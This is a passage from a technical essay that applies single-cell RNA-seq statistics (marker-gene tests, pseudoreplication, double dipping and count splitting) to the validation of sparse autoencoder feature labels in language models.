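Most gene counts and most feature activations are zero. Vargo and Gilbert (2020), in *A rank-based marker selection method for high throughput scRNA-seq data*, put the share of zeros in single-cell data at roughly 90% and explain why ranks suit such data. Because so many cells tie at zero, ranking places a little expression far from none. It also shrinks the difference between counts of 500 and 1,000, which is often unimportant for identifying a cell.

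For a sparse feature, these ties make the AUC depend almost entirely on sensitivity. If a feature is simply on or off, is active on a share $s$ of the snippets with the concept, and is active on a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + s - f}{2}.$$

Since $f$ is close to zero for nearly any sparse feature, the AUC is about $(1+s)/2$. Feature A from the previous section has an AUC of about 0.80 and Feature B about 0.95, so a labeller who ranked features by AUC would choose B, despite its far lower precision.

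The ranking of the two features depends on which variable is used to predict the other. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines one AUC for how well the label predicts activation, and an "inverse" AUC for how well activation predicts the concept. The figures of 0.80 and 0.95 are inverse AUCs. The formula for the other AUC uses precision in place of sensitivity, and the order reverses, with Feature A at 0.87 and Feature B at 0.54.

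The AUC also depends on how ties are counted. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) labels units of image networks with whichever concept has the highest AUC, but its printed formula gives no credit for ties. That formula would score the seven-snippet example at 8/12, or 0.67, Feature A at about 0.60, and a feature that was never active at 0 instead of 0.5. This probably makes little difference for neurons that are rarely at exactly zero, but it would make many good SAE features look close to useless.

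### Fold-change and percent expressing

A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if chance were the only cause. It doesn't measure the size of the difference, so biologists also report effect sizes, such as the AUC and Cohen's $d$, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation. The most familiar effect size is probably the log fold-change, the logarithm (usually to base 2) of the ratio of average expression inside the cluster to average expression outside it. In base 2, a value of 1 means twice as much expression inside, and 2 means four times as much. In the seven-snippet example, the ratio is 3/0.75 = 4, so the log fold-change is 2.

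This ratio becomes unstable when the lower average is near zero, so programs add a small constant first, and the choice of constant changes the result. Pullin and McCarthy found that the two leading packages, Seurat and Scanpy, use different formulas. Seurat averages the expression values and adds 1. Scanpy averages their logarithms, converts the result back, and adds one billionth. For two cells with expression values of 0 and 15, the average is 7.5 in Seurat and 3 in Scanpy. If no cell in a cluster expresses a gene, Scanpy's fold-change becomes extremely large or extremely small, because one side of the ratio is only a billionth.

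Ratios cause a similar problem for features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a score that divides a token's frequency when a feature is active by its frequency overall. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of a million tokens, and these include every occurrence of some rare token. If the token occurs $m$ times, the score is $(m/100)/(m/1{,}000{,}000)$, which is 10,000 whatever $m$ is. So a token that accounts for 90 of the 100 activations gets the same score as one that accounts for only one. Ranking features by how often they are active did no better in the same experiments. It selected features that were nearly always on, and the top token for every one was "the".

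"Percent expressing" figures give the share of cells that express a gene inside the cluster and the share that express it outside, rather than a ratio. These are the gene's sensitivity and its false positive rate, and a labeller needs both. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), an early example from image networks, accepts a label for a neuron if at least 80% of the images retrieved for that label activate it. One neuron received the label "cross walk" because 88.7% of the images retrieved for it activated the neuron. A neuron active on every image would pass with any label, so the paper then runs a rank-sum test on held-out images. Vargo and Gilbert describe a marker method that instead sets a minimum share inside the cell type and a maximum share outside it.

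### The benchmark of marker-gene methods

Pullin and McCarthy compared 59 ways of selecting marker genes, including variants of the three tests, more elaborate statistical models and a neural network. They used 14 real datasets of about 3,000 to 60,000 cells and over 170 simulated ones. They checked whether each method recovered the markers built into the simulated data and the markers experts had listed for eight of the real datasets. They also tested how well another program could assign cells to clusters using only each method's top five genes per cluster.

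The rank-sum test, Student's t-test and logistic regression, all simple tests, did best overall. On one of the real datasets, the blood cells from Seurat's tutorial, Student's t-test recovered all the tutorial's markers for seven of the nine clusters, while Cepo, a newer method, did so for two. The elaborate methods were often slow as well. On the largest dataset, edgeR, a package designed for older kinds of gene data, took more than ten hours, while Scanpy's default took under 15 seconds.

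Expert lists are an imperfect standard because the experts who wrote a tutorial may have found its markers with the same tests being compared. The simulations and the prediction task don't have this problem, and the simple tests did well on those too. Vargo and Gilbert, who judged methods by how much information the chosen genes gave about the clusters, found only small differences between methods and also recommend fast ones. Someone testing millions of features can reasonably start with a rank-sum test.

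Methods that return only a few genes had high precision and low recall. In the simulations, the benchmark counted 20 genes per cluster as true markers, so a method that returned three could recover at most 15% of them. This affected NS-Forest, which scores markers by F-beta. Low recall would be a serious fault in a method meant to find every marker, but less serious in one meant to find a short combination of genes that identifies a cell type. A feature label is more like the short combination, because a reader wants one good description rather than twenty.

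Seurat and Scanpy, the most widely used packages, use similar methods, but in many clusters their default settings produced top-20 gene lists with fewer than half of the genes in common. Scanpy selects only genes with higher expression in the cluster, whereas Seurat by default also selects genes with lower expression. Scanpy ranks genes by the test statistic, and Seurat ranks them by p-value.

Seurat ranks genes by p-value and breaks ties by fold-change. On large datasets, many p-values came out as exactly zero, because there were thousands of cells and the same data had already been used to form the clusters (double dipping, the subject of the next section). A computer's usual number format can't store a positive number below about $10^{-323}$, so smaller p-values become zero. When more genes had p-values of zero than the analyst asked for, the top of the list was ranked only by fold-change,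 even if the analyst had chosen a rank-sum test.

This would happen very quickly with features. On the million snippets in the previous section's example, Feature A and Feature B would both have a p-value of zero, so the test would give no reason to prefer either.

### Why a significant difference is not enough

With enough data, a test can detect a difference too small to be useful. Suppose 100,000 out of a million snippets contain a concept, and a feature is active on 2% of those and 1% of the rest. The p-value is far below $10^{-100}$, but the AUC is only 0.505. A reader who saw the feature active on a snippet could conclude very little about whether it contains the concept.

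A gene can also show a large relative difference and still be a poor marker. If it is barely detectable in the cluster and almost absent elsewhere, its fold-change may be high, but most cells in the cluster will show none of it. Pullin and McCarthy found that ranking by the absolute size of the fold-change mostly selected genes of this kind. Vargo and Gilbert add that a biologist can't easily use a weakly expressed gene to see a cell type or to sort its cells from the rest.

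The genes that differ across clusters also need not be the genes that formed them, as *Cluster LOCO* (He and Allen, 2026) points out. The paper measures a gene's contribution by withholding that gene and checking how much worse a classifier then predicts the cluster labels of new cells. With features, the same problem arises when a label names a concept that merely accompanies the real trigger. Algebra often comes with mathematical typesetting commands, so a feature that responds to those commands would pass a test for algebra. Rewriting the equations in words and running the model again would show whether the feature responds to the algebra or to the commands.

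### Choosing the comparison group

Seurat and Scanpy use one-versus-rest tests, which compare a cluster with all the cells outside it, pooled together. Pairwise tests instead compare the cluster with each other cluster separately. With nine clusters, each gene then gets eight p-values for a given cluster, and the program has to combine them. The package scran offers several rules for doing this. Its "any" rule favours genes that separate the cluster from at least one other cluster. Its "all" rule takes the largest p-value, so a gene must separate the cluster from every other cluster.

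Neither approach is best for every purpose. In the blood data, all the methods did poorly at recovering the tutorial's markers for naive and memory CD4 T cells, mainly because the expert list for these clusters includes *IL7R*. This gene separates T cells in general from other blood cells, but it doesn't separate these two subtypes from each other. By contrast, *PECAM1* distinguished certain T cells from other T cells in another blood dataset, but cells elsewhere in the sample also expressed it, so it was a poor marker against the whole pool.

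Pairwise testing should help with such cases, but scran's pairwise methods did rather badly in the benchmark. For a cluster of interneurons (a type of brain cell), one method using the "any" rule chose two genes that were strongly expressed only in a different cluster. These genes separate the two clusters but are unsuitable as labels for interneurons.

The same choice affects feature labels. Take a feature that responds mainly to algebra. Suppose that 10,000 of a million snippets are about mathematics and 4,000 of those are algebra, including 500 about quadratic equations. The feature is active on 80% of the algebra, 95% of the quadratic equations, 2% of the other mathematics and 0.1% of everything else. These are one-versus-rest results for three possible labels:

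| Label | Active inside | Active outside | AUC | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33% | 0.10% | 0.67 | 77% | 0.46 |
| Algebra | 80% | 0.11% | 0.90 | 74% | 0.77 |
| Quadratic equations | 95% | 0.38% | 0.97 | 11% | 0.20 |

All three labels have a p-value of zero. A labeller who tried only "mathematics" would find the feature over 300 times as active on mathematics as on other text, with a precision of 77%, and might well accept that label. Comparing algebra with the rest of mathematics shows that the label is too broad, because the feature is active on 80% of algebra text and 2% of other mathematics text. A test against random text identifies the broad family, as *IL7R* does for T cells, but this feature belongs to one branch of it.

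Choosing by AUC leads to the opposite mistake, because "quadratic equations" scores highest. Bykov and colleagues found the same tendency in image networks, where the concept with the highest AUC was usually a single narrow class. For one neuron, a label covering recreational vehicles, trailer trucks and garbage trucks had an AUC of 0.96. When they required concepts to cover at least 1% of the images, the best label became a broad mix of public transport and motor vehicles, with exclusions, and the AUC fell to 0.82. A minimum size excludes very narrow labels, but someone has to choose it. With F1, "algebra" scores higher even without a minimum size, because F1 also counts the active snippets that a label misses.

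Testing every pair of concepts would be impractical because there are too many of them and, unlike clusters, they overlap and nest. For example, a feature for algebra can't separate algebra from equations, and it shouldn't. It makes more sense to compare each label with a few closely related ones, using only the snippets on which the two labels disagree.

One-versus-rest scores also depend on what goes into the "rest". *ESSI* (2026) selects SAE features for concepts in images by taking each feature's share of the total activation on one concept's images and subtracting its share on images of all the other concepts. It counts only the part of each image that shows the concept, since backgrounds are common to many concepts. A feature for dogs would still look specific to "poodle" if the list of concepts had no other breeds.

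### Tokens from one document, cells from one donor

The p-values above assume that every cell or snippet is independent. Cells from one person share that person's genes and environment, so a thousand cells from one donor provide much less evidence about people in general than one cell from each of a thousand donors. Treating related measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication.

In *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021) simulated two groups of donors that did not differ, so any significant result was false. With five donors per group and 50 cells per donor, a popular method that treated cells as independent found a significant difference 56% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 500 cells per donor, the error rate rose to 86%, because the method treated the extra cells as independent evidence even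 though there were no more donors. Averaging each donor's cells before testing lowered the rate to about 2%, which is somewhat conservative.

Testing by donor instead of by cell can change a study's conclusions. A first single-cell study of Alzheimer's disease found most of its differentially expressed genes in neurons, which were also the most numerous cells. *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* reanalysed the data by donor and found 96% of the differences in microglia, the brain's immune cells, compared with 3% in the original analysis. Some researchers now use cell-level tests only as a first screen. *Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets and remodeling of intercellular communication*, a study of Behçet's disease, ran a rank-sum test on individual cells, acknowledged the problem, and repeated the comparison with one average per donor.

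Text has the same structure. A document that mentions a watermelon once will probably mention it again, and a language model computes each token's activation partly from the tokens before it. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from British fiction, in which male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors used it 169 times. A chi-squared test, which treats every word as independent, gives a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by men came from one book, and only five of the 409 books contained the name. A rank-sum test on books gives a p-value of 0.19, and Welch's t-test gives 0.44.

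If each document supplies $m$ snippets, and the correlation between snippets from the same document is $\rho$, then by a standard formula from survey statistics, $n$ snippets are equivalent to about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 snippets, 50 from each of 20 documents, are equivalent to about 64 independent ones.

The damage depends on how the concept is distributed across documents. If every document has some snippets with the concept and some without, differences between documents partly cancel out. This is often true for marker genes, because most donors contribute cells to several clusters. If whole documents have the concept or lack it, as with the language a text is written in, each document's peculiarities fall entirely on one side of the comparison. A test on snippets could then give a significant result because of one author's habits rather than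 the concept.

The usual remedy is to test documents instead of tokens. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, takes each feature's highest activation in an episode and calculates Cohen's $d$ over 100 to 200 episodes per concept. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) judges features on passages from separate documents. A permutation test is another option. It shuffles the labels on whole documents many times and counts how often the shuffled data show as large a difference as the real data. Mildenberger (2023) notes in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* that the test needs no assumption about how words are spread within or across documents.

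Separate documents may not be independent either, if one copies another. *VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) had this problem with proteins, which come in families with a common ancestor. Yu and Olson trained a classifier on the SAE features of a protein-design model. Its AUC on new proteins was 0.88 when they split the proteins at random, but 0.82 when they kept each family on one side of the split. At an earlier layer, the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.60. News stories from the same agency, or pages built from one template, should likewise stay on the same side of the split.

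### A procedure for features

No published work seems to set out the whole of the following procedure for SAE labels, though most of the steps have precedents.

1. List candidate concepts. A language model can propose them from the activating examples, and the list should include broader, narrower and neighbouring concepts. For the algebra feature, it might contain mathematics, geometry, quadratic equations, mathematical typesetting and single letters used as variables.
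2. Collect snippets from many documents, including some on which the feature is inactive, and annotate every snippet for every concept. The annotator, human or model, should not see the activations.
3. Combine the snippets from each document into one value, and run a rank-sum test for each concept.
4. Use the p-values only to discard concepts that chance could explain, after correcting for the number of tests. Rank the rest by effect size, and report the share active inside and outside, the precision and the F1 score.
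5. Compare the best label with its near neighbours.
6. Repeat the measurements for the chosen label on new documents.

The second step takes the most work, because the labeller has to create the table that biologists get from the sequencing machine. It is also easy to get wrong. Feature A misses 400 snippets with the concept, but 500 randomly chosen inactive snippets would contain on average only 0.2 of them, so the feature's sensitivity would probably look perfect. The labeller has to add snippets with the concept, found without using the feature, and then weight the results to match ordinary text. A sample can also contain no inputs that activate the feature. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) ran t-tests on SAE features using simple videos of a moving ball, and most features were never active on them. The t-test gives no result for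 a feature that is zero on every input, because it has no variance, so what the feature does on other videos remains unknown.

For the comparison with neighbours, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend hard negatives, examples that resemble the concept but lack it. They also describe a check for "descriptive collision", in which one description fits unrelated features. If "algebra" fits twenty features equally well, it may be accurate for all of them, but a reader can't use it to tell them apart. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses a procedure close to steps 3 to 6. It ranks features by their association with a known physical property, measures the best ones again on separate data, and then compares events that match in other respects. With text, a labeller could compare algebra and geometry snippets that contain equal amounts of typesetting.

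### Comparing collections of text

Researchers also use features to find out how two collections of text differ. This reverses the labelling task, because the groups are known and the features are the candidate differences. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* runs documents through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features. For each feature, it calculates the share of documents in each collection on which the feature is active, then subtracts one share from the other. This is the difference in percent expressing, with the document as the unit. When there are several collections, the method subtracts the highest share among the others from the target's share. This is a pairwise comparison with the strict "all" rule, since a feature ranks highly only if it is active on a larger share of documents in the target than in every other collection.

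The method worked reasonably well when the researchers tested it on known differences. They had a model rewrite responses in different tones, and they took film descriptions from different genres. A language model then rated the labels of the top five features against the true difference, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related idea. The average score was 0.8 for tones and 0.75 for genres. The researchers also compared Grok-4 with nine other models on the same 1,000 prompts, and inferred from the features that Grok-4 more often clarified ambiguous questions and invited further interaction. A language model that read the responses confirmed differences of 20 and 46 percentage points. The feature method used 3.5 million tokens across three such comparisons, compared with more than 25 million for methods that had a language model read everything.

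The labels were less reliable than the differences. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of this work by Nick and Lily, lists the top features for text rewritten in an "organized" tone. Two concern questions and answers. The third is labelled "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms", although the task had nothing to do with the Qt software. The feature may have responded to the letter Q in a question-and-answer layout. Nick and Lily advise looking at the texts themselves, and the later version of the method includes writing new labels for the top 200 features before interpreting them.

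A related method looks for features that predict an outcome, such as which headlines get more clicks. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful for this kind of search, in which nobody knows the relevant concepts beforehand. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the steps. A statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model then describes each feature by contrasting texts that strongly activate it with texts on which it is zero. These zero-activation texts give the labeller a comparison group, which labelling from top examples lacks. The paper's own contribution is to hold chosen variables fixed while selecting features. For instance, if one collection contains more sports stories than the other, comparing sports stories only with other sports stories prevents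 a difference in topic from being mistaken for a difference in style.

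## Double dipping in cell clusters and in feature labels

The tests in the previous section assume that the analyst defined the two groups without using the data under test. Marker-gene analysis usually breaks this assumption, because the analyst tests the same gene counts that were used to form the clusters. This is double dipping, which means using the same data to form and test a hypothesis without correcting for the reuse. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) traces warnings about the practice back to the 1940s and quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

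Some ways of checking feature labels also involve double dipping. Using fresh data fixes most of these checks, but it doesn't fix the problem in cell clusters. A small example shows why.

### A large difference in pure noise

We can simulate the expression of one gene in 100 cells of a single type by drawing 100 values from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We then split the values at their median and compare the 50 highest with the 50 lowest using a t-test.

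On average, the upper half has a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and the lower half has a mean of about −0.80. The variance within each half is only $1 - 2/\pi$, or about 0.36, because each half covers just part of the original range. So

$$t \approx \frac{0.80 - (-0.80)}{\sqrt{0.36/50 + 0.36/50}} \approx 13.$$

The p-value is around $10^{-23}$, although there is only one group of cells. If a coin toss had split the cells in two, $t$ would fall between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases. More data makes the false result look stronger, because $t$ grows with the square root of the number of cells. With 10,000 cells, $t$ would be about 132.

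The two halves do have different means. But the p-value is valid only if the grouping is independent of the values, and a median split groups the data by those values alone.

Clustering does the same thing with many genes at once. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, simulated 500 cells with five genes and drew every count from the same distribution. They then split the cells into two clusters using k-means, which divides cells into a chosen number of compact groups. All five genes had small p-values for a difference between the clusters. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, repeated a one-gene version 2,000 times with another clustering algorithm, and the p-values were again far too small.

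Double dipping does more harm when the real groups are less distinct. In simulations by Neufeld, Perry and Witten, a standard 90% confidence interval for the difference between two clusters contained the true value 37% of the time when the data had no real clusters. This rose to 86% when the clusters were moderately distinct and 91% when they were very distinct. Platelets and B cells differ so much that almost any clustering would separate them, so double dipping probably does little harm there. It matters more when an analyst raises the resolution and gets two clusters of T cells that may not be different subtypes.

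### Why new cells don't help

The usual way to avoid double dipping is to form the hypothesis on one half of the data and test it on the other. For clusters, the analyst would find the clusters in one half of the cells and test the genes in the other half. But the held-out cells have no cluster labels, and the analyst can only assign them to clusters using their gene counts, which are the same counts being tested.

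In the median example, suppose the first 50 cells have a median of 0.05. The analyst splits the other 50 cells at 0.05 and tests the difference in means. The cells above 0.05 have a higher mean than those below it, and $t$ is about 9.4. Splitting and testing the first 50 cells would have given about the same value.

Splitting the genes doesn't work well either. An analyst could cluster the cells using half of the genes, test the other half, and then swap the halves. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues point out that this gives valid p-values in their simulation, but the p-values from the two halves refer to two different sets of clusters. A biologist usually wants a p-value for every gene on the same set of clusters.

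By definition, cells above a fixed cut-off have higher expression than cells below it in any sample. The test on new cells correctly detects this difference, but it doesn't show whether there are two kinds of cell, which is what the biologist wanted to know.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Neufeld, Gao and colleagues propose count splitting, which divides the counts themselves. The program randomly assigns each RNA copy to a training table or a test table with equal probability. A cell with 36 copies of *MS4A1* might have 17 in the training table and 19 in the test table. The analyst finds clusters in the training table and tests genes in the test table. Both tables contain every cell, so the analyst doesn't have to assign new cells to clusters.

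It may seem that the two parts of one count must be related. Two effects work against each other. For a fixed total of 36, a larger training part means a smaller test part. But totals vary from cell to cell, and a larger training part also suggests a larger total. With a fair coin, the covariance between the parts is

$$\text{Cov}(X^{\text{train}}, X^{\text{test}}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\text{Var}(X) - \text{E}(X)\big).$$

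The effects cancel when the variance of the counts equals their mean, as it does for the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. The two parts are fully independent if and only if the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

Real gene counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. They are commonly modelled with a negative binomial distribution, which has variance $\Lambda + \Lambda^2/b$ for a mean of $\Lambda$, so a smaller $b$ means more extra variance. For a fair coin, the formula that Neufeld, Gao and colleagues derive for the correlation between the two parts simplifies to $r/(r+2)$, where $r = \Lambda/b$. The correlation is about 0.05 for $r = 0.1$ and a third for $r = 1$. In their simulations with 200 cells, p-values were close to correct for small $r$ and approached those of plain double dipping as $r$ grew. Count splitting also loses some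 power, because a fair coin leaves half of the counts for testing, which roughly doubles the variance of each estimated effect.

Selective inference keeps all the data and changes the p-value instead. It compares the observed difference with those that would usually appear in datasets that have no real difference but produce the same clusters. In the median example, splitting one group at its median always gives a gap of about 1.6, so a gap of 1.6 is unsurprising. Hivert and colleagues describe their version as shifting the two clusters closer together along one gene and running the clustering again. If the program still finds the same clusters, the evidence that this gene separates them is stronger.

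This requires a lot of knowledge about the data and the algorithm. The test by Hivert and colleagues assumes normally distributed values with a known variance, which in practice they estimate. It also loses power if a third cluster lies between the two, so they added a version that tests pairs of neighbouring clusters. Neufeld, Perry and Witten add that the analyst must be able to state the selection rule formally, which rules out informal exploration. If the data only just led to the chosen hypothesis, the confidence interval can be extremely wide.

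A third approach, a program called ClusterDE, compares the real data with simulated data from a single cell type. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic control removes spurious discoveries from double dipping*, describe four steps:

1. Take the cells in two doubtful clusters and simulate the same number of cells from one uniform type. The simulated genes keep the means, variances and correlations of the real ones.
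2. Divide the simulated cells into two clusters with the same algorithm.
3. Run the same test on the real and simulated clusters, and give each gene a score that rises as its p-value falls.
4. Subtract each gene's simulated score from its real score, and keep the genes for which the difference is large.

The gene in the median example would get about the same score in both datasets, so its difference would be close to zero. For genes that aren't markers, positive and negative differences should be equally common. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false, and the program uses this estimate to set its cut-off.

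Song and colleagues tested this on simulated cells of one type, where every reported marker is false. They aimed for a false discovery rate of 5%, meaning that on average at most 5% of the reported genes should be false. Seurat's ordinary procedure had a rate of 100% with all five tests. ClusterDE kept the rate below 5% with the rank-sum test, the t-test and logistic regression, but had rates of 28% and 16% with two tests that assume particular distributions. In an earlier paper, *ClusterDE* (2023), Song, Li and colleagues also used five real datasets that each contained a single cell line. The other methods reported thousands of genes, often more than half of those measured. ClusterDE reported none in 22 of 25 combinations of dataset and test.

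ClusterDE relies on a definition by Song and colleagues, who count two cell types as distinct only if their marker genes have two separate peaks of expression, one for each type. They argue that without outside knowledge, no one can tell whether two indistinct clusters are subtypes or arbitrary sections of a continuum. This rule is reasonable for an atlas of cell types, but it could reject a subtype that a biologist has good independent reasons to recognise.

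Splitting the cells can still help if each half is clustered and tested independently, as Wang, Lin and Zhao (2024) do in *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering*. A gene scores highly only if it differs between clusters in the same direction in both halves. In pure noise the two halves produce unrelated clusters, so the directions agree only by chance. Their proof assumes normally distributed data and only weak dependence among the genes that aren't markers. *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* (DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues, 2024) intervenes earlier, using artificial "knockoff" genes to stop the algorithm from making too many clusters.

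### Where splitting the counts fails

Data thinning and data fission have since extended count splitting to distributions other than the Poisson. In *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) found two serious problems with using these methods on clusters.

To split negative binomial counts into independent parts, the analyst must know how much extra variance the counts have. This differs between cell types, so they would need to know the cell types before splitting the data to find them. An estimate from all the cells together is wrong for each type and leaves the two parts correlated.

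Even a small correlation matters in a large dataset. For one normally distributed gene and two clusters found by k-means, Hivert and colleagues derive how far it shifts the t statistic. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two parts and $n$ is the number of cells, then $t$ has an average of

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\pi/2 - \rho^2}}$$

instead of zero. Setting $\rho = 1$ and $n = 100$ gives 13.2, the result of the median split. With $\rho = 0.1$, the average is only 0.8 for 100 cells, which raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 13%. For 10,000 cells the average is 8, and nearly every test gives a false positive. This is a reason for caution about simulations with a few hundred cells, since a leftover correlation that looks harmless there may not be harmless in a modern dataset.

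The second problem is that genes are correlated. Splitting makes the training part of each gene independent of its own test part, but not of the test parts of other genes. Hivert and colleagues took 454 granulocytes (a type of white blood cell) from one donor's bone marrow, in which they expected no clusters. They split the counts of the 500 most variable genes and formed two clusters from the training parts. All the tests on the test parts were significant at the 5% level. When they clustered and tested each gene separately, 5% of the tests were significant, as should happen when there are no clusters. But each gene then has its own clusters, and none of them describes a cell type.

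Whether these results are false positives depends on the question being tested. Genes in a shared network rise and fall together in expression, so some granulocytes may really have more of a whole set of RNAs than others. If so, a split along that gradient would show up in both parts of the data. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues designed count splitting partly for continuous change of this kind. Hivert and colleagues treat these results as errors because the cells are all of one type. Their experiment shows that a valid test for a difference between clusters doesn't test whether the clusters are separate types.

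Neural networks add another way for the data to leak. *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* (Qu, 2026) studied models that describe each cell as a mixture of gene programs, which are sets of genes that tend to be active together. In many of these models, a small network called an encoder uses a cell's counts to calculate how much the cell uses each program. Qu used 104,400 cells from a lupus study. In each run, Qu shuffled the counts of 300 genes among cells of the same type from the same donor, so that any link between these genes and a program would be false.

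Reusing all the counts gave a significant result for 36% of shuffled gene-program pairs, instead of the expected 5%. Ordinary count splitting gave 38%. The model was trained on a separate half of the counts, but the encoder calculated each cell's program use from the test half, which included the count of the gene under test. The same leak occurs when held-out cells are assigned to clusters by the genes under test. Qu instead splits the counts into three parts, one for training the model, one as the encoder's input and one for the test. This reduced the rate to 7.7%, which Qu describes as a large reduction rather than exact control.

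*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends selective inference to clusters that an algorithm finds in an encoder's output. The method tracks how the clusters would change as the difference between them in one gene grows or shrinks, recalculating the encoder's output each time. It assumes normally distributed data with a known covariance, and an encoder trained on other data. If the encoder was trained on the same cells, its training becomes part of how the hypothesis was selected from the data, and the method's guarantee no longer applies.

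### Circular steps in feature labelling

Feature labelling can reuse data in several ways, and they aren't equally serious. No single source seems to sort them as follows.

| Step | How serious it is | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether activation is higher on the top activating examples | Double dipping, with a result known in advance | Nothing; the test has no use |
| Grading a label on the examples that suggested it | Double dipping | Grading it on new text |
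| Letting the annotator see the activations | Can bring double dipping back, even on new text | Hiding the activations |
| Trying many labels on one test set and reporting the best score | Milder, if the test set is large | Scoring the winner again on new text |
| Reporting only features that looked good | Selective reporting, plus double dipping if the choice used the reported scores | Including a random sample of features |
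| Using text that trained the SAE | Usually mild | Using other text |

The test on top examples is a median split with a much higher cut-off. Suppose a researcher takes a feature's 50 top examples, calls them the "bridge" group, and reports that average activation is much higher in that group than on random text. This would be true of any feature, even one that responds to nothing recognisable, because the researcher chose the examples by their activation. Taking the top 50 examples from new text would not help, just as clustering new cells does not help.

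Grading a label on the examples that suggested it can make a meaningless label look good, because the labeller has many possible themes to choose from. The problem is less obvious here because the label might still not fit. Suppose a feature is active on snippets at random, and a labeller who sees 20 of them can recognise 10,000 unrelated concepts, each present in 10% of all text. On average, a given concept will appear in two of the 20 snippets. The chance that it appears in eight or more is only about 0.04%, but with 10,000 concepts, about four will do so by luck. A labeller who picks a concept that appears in eight can report that it is present in 40% of the examples, four times the base rate, with a p-value of 0.0004. In 20 new activating snippets, the same concept would appear about twice.

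*Case Study*, a critical assessment of the evidence for SAE features, calls this kind of check circular and describes the usual practice as "discovery-set evaluation". The criticism is correct, but the practical harm varies, as it does for clusters. If all 20 examples mention the Golden Gate Bridge, luck is not a plausible explanation, because hardly any ordinary text mentions it. Vague labels such as "formal language" or "contrast between ideas" are riskier because they fit a lot of text anyway. Grading the label on new top examples would remove the circularity but would still give little evidence about weaker activations.

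The third problem arises during annotation. Highlighting the active tokens helps someone write a label, but it could influence the annotator who checks that label. An annotator who sees a highlighted word in an article about San Francisco may decide that the passage is close enough to "Golden Gate Bridge", but reject the same passage without the highlight. The annotation then depends partly on the activation, as a held-out cell's cluster depends on the gene under test.

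### Choosing the best of many

Trying several labels and keeping the best one is sensible, but its score is likely to be too high because the label was chosen partly by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose that ten candidate labels all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on 100 snippets. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 77% on average. With 1,000 snippets, it would be about 72%. Labels tested on the same snippets tend to share some errors, which makes the inflation smaller.

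The winner's curse is strongest when the candidates are about equally good. In the simulations of Neufeld, Perry and Witten, a standard 90% confidence interval for the winner contained its true value less than 1% of the time when all candidates were equal, and 89% of the time when one was clearly better. Correcting for the number of candidates helps on average but not in every case. In a setting with one better candidate, the corrected interval contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a worse candidate won. A label's score would therefore be least reliable when the label was also the wrong choice.

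If the candidates are equally accurate, choosing any of them loses no accuracy, and the researcher is wrong only about how good the label is. This is one reason to treat the winner's curse as milder than grading a label on its own examples, where the label may have no merit. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) identifies a safe kind of reuse. After a team has chosen the highest-scoring language model on a set of test items, it can use the same items to decide whether an update is better without making false upgrades more common, because the winner's inflated score is harder to beat. The proof requires independent test items and an update that the team fixed in advance, so it would not cover someone who keeps rewriting a label after seeing which snippets it got wrong.

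Choosing which features to report raises a similar issue. A paper might show five features with excellent labels out of a dictionary of 30,000. If the researchers chose the five by their scores and report those same scores, the scores will tend to be too high because of the winner's curse. If they scored the five again on new text, the new scores are fair for those features but provide almost no evidence about the other 29,995. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adds that none of the usual ways of validating features, including automated scoring of labels, controls the share of false discoveries when researchers check thousands of features.

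Guo and colleagues follow sound practice in their study of features that affect a model's answers. They chose the features with 7,063 prompts and used a separate 1,755 prompts for every estimate they report.

Reusing the SAE's training text is probably the least serious item in the table. Training fitted the SAE's features to activation vectors from that text, so the text is not new to the SAE and, by the standard of Mizui and colleagues, the usual guarantees don't apply. But nothing in the training formula refers to a concept, so training doesn't push a feature towards agreement with anyone's label. The main risk is a feature that fits a passage repeated many times in the training text. Such a feature could look like a detector for the passage's topic but be inactive on all other text about that topic. Using other text removes this risk with little extra effort.

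### Why fresh text works for labels

Fresh data doesn't fix double dipping in cell clusters, because the analyst has to use the gene under test to assign each new cell to a cluster. Testing a feature label on new text avoids this problem if the annotator decides from the text alone whether the concept is present, since the model and the SAE compute the activation without using the annotation.

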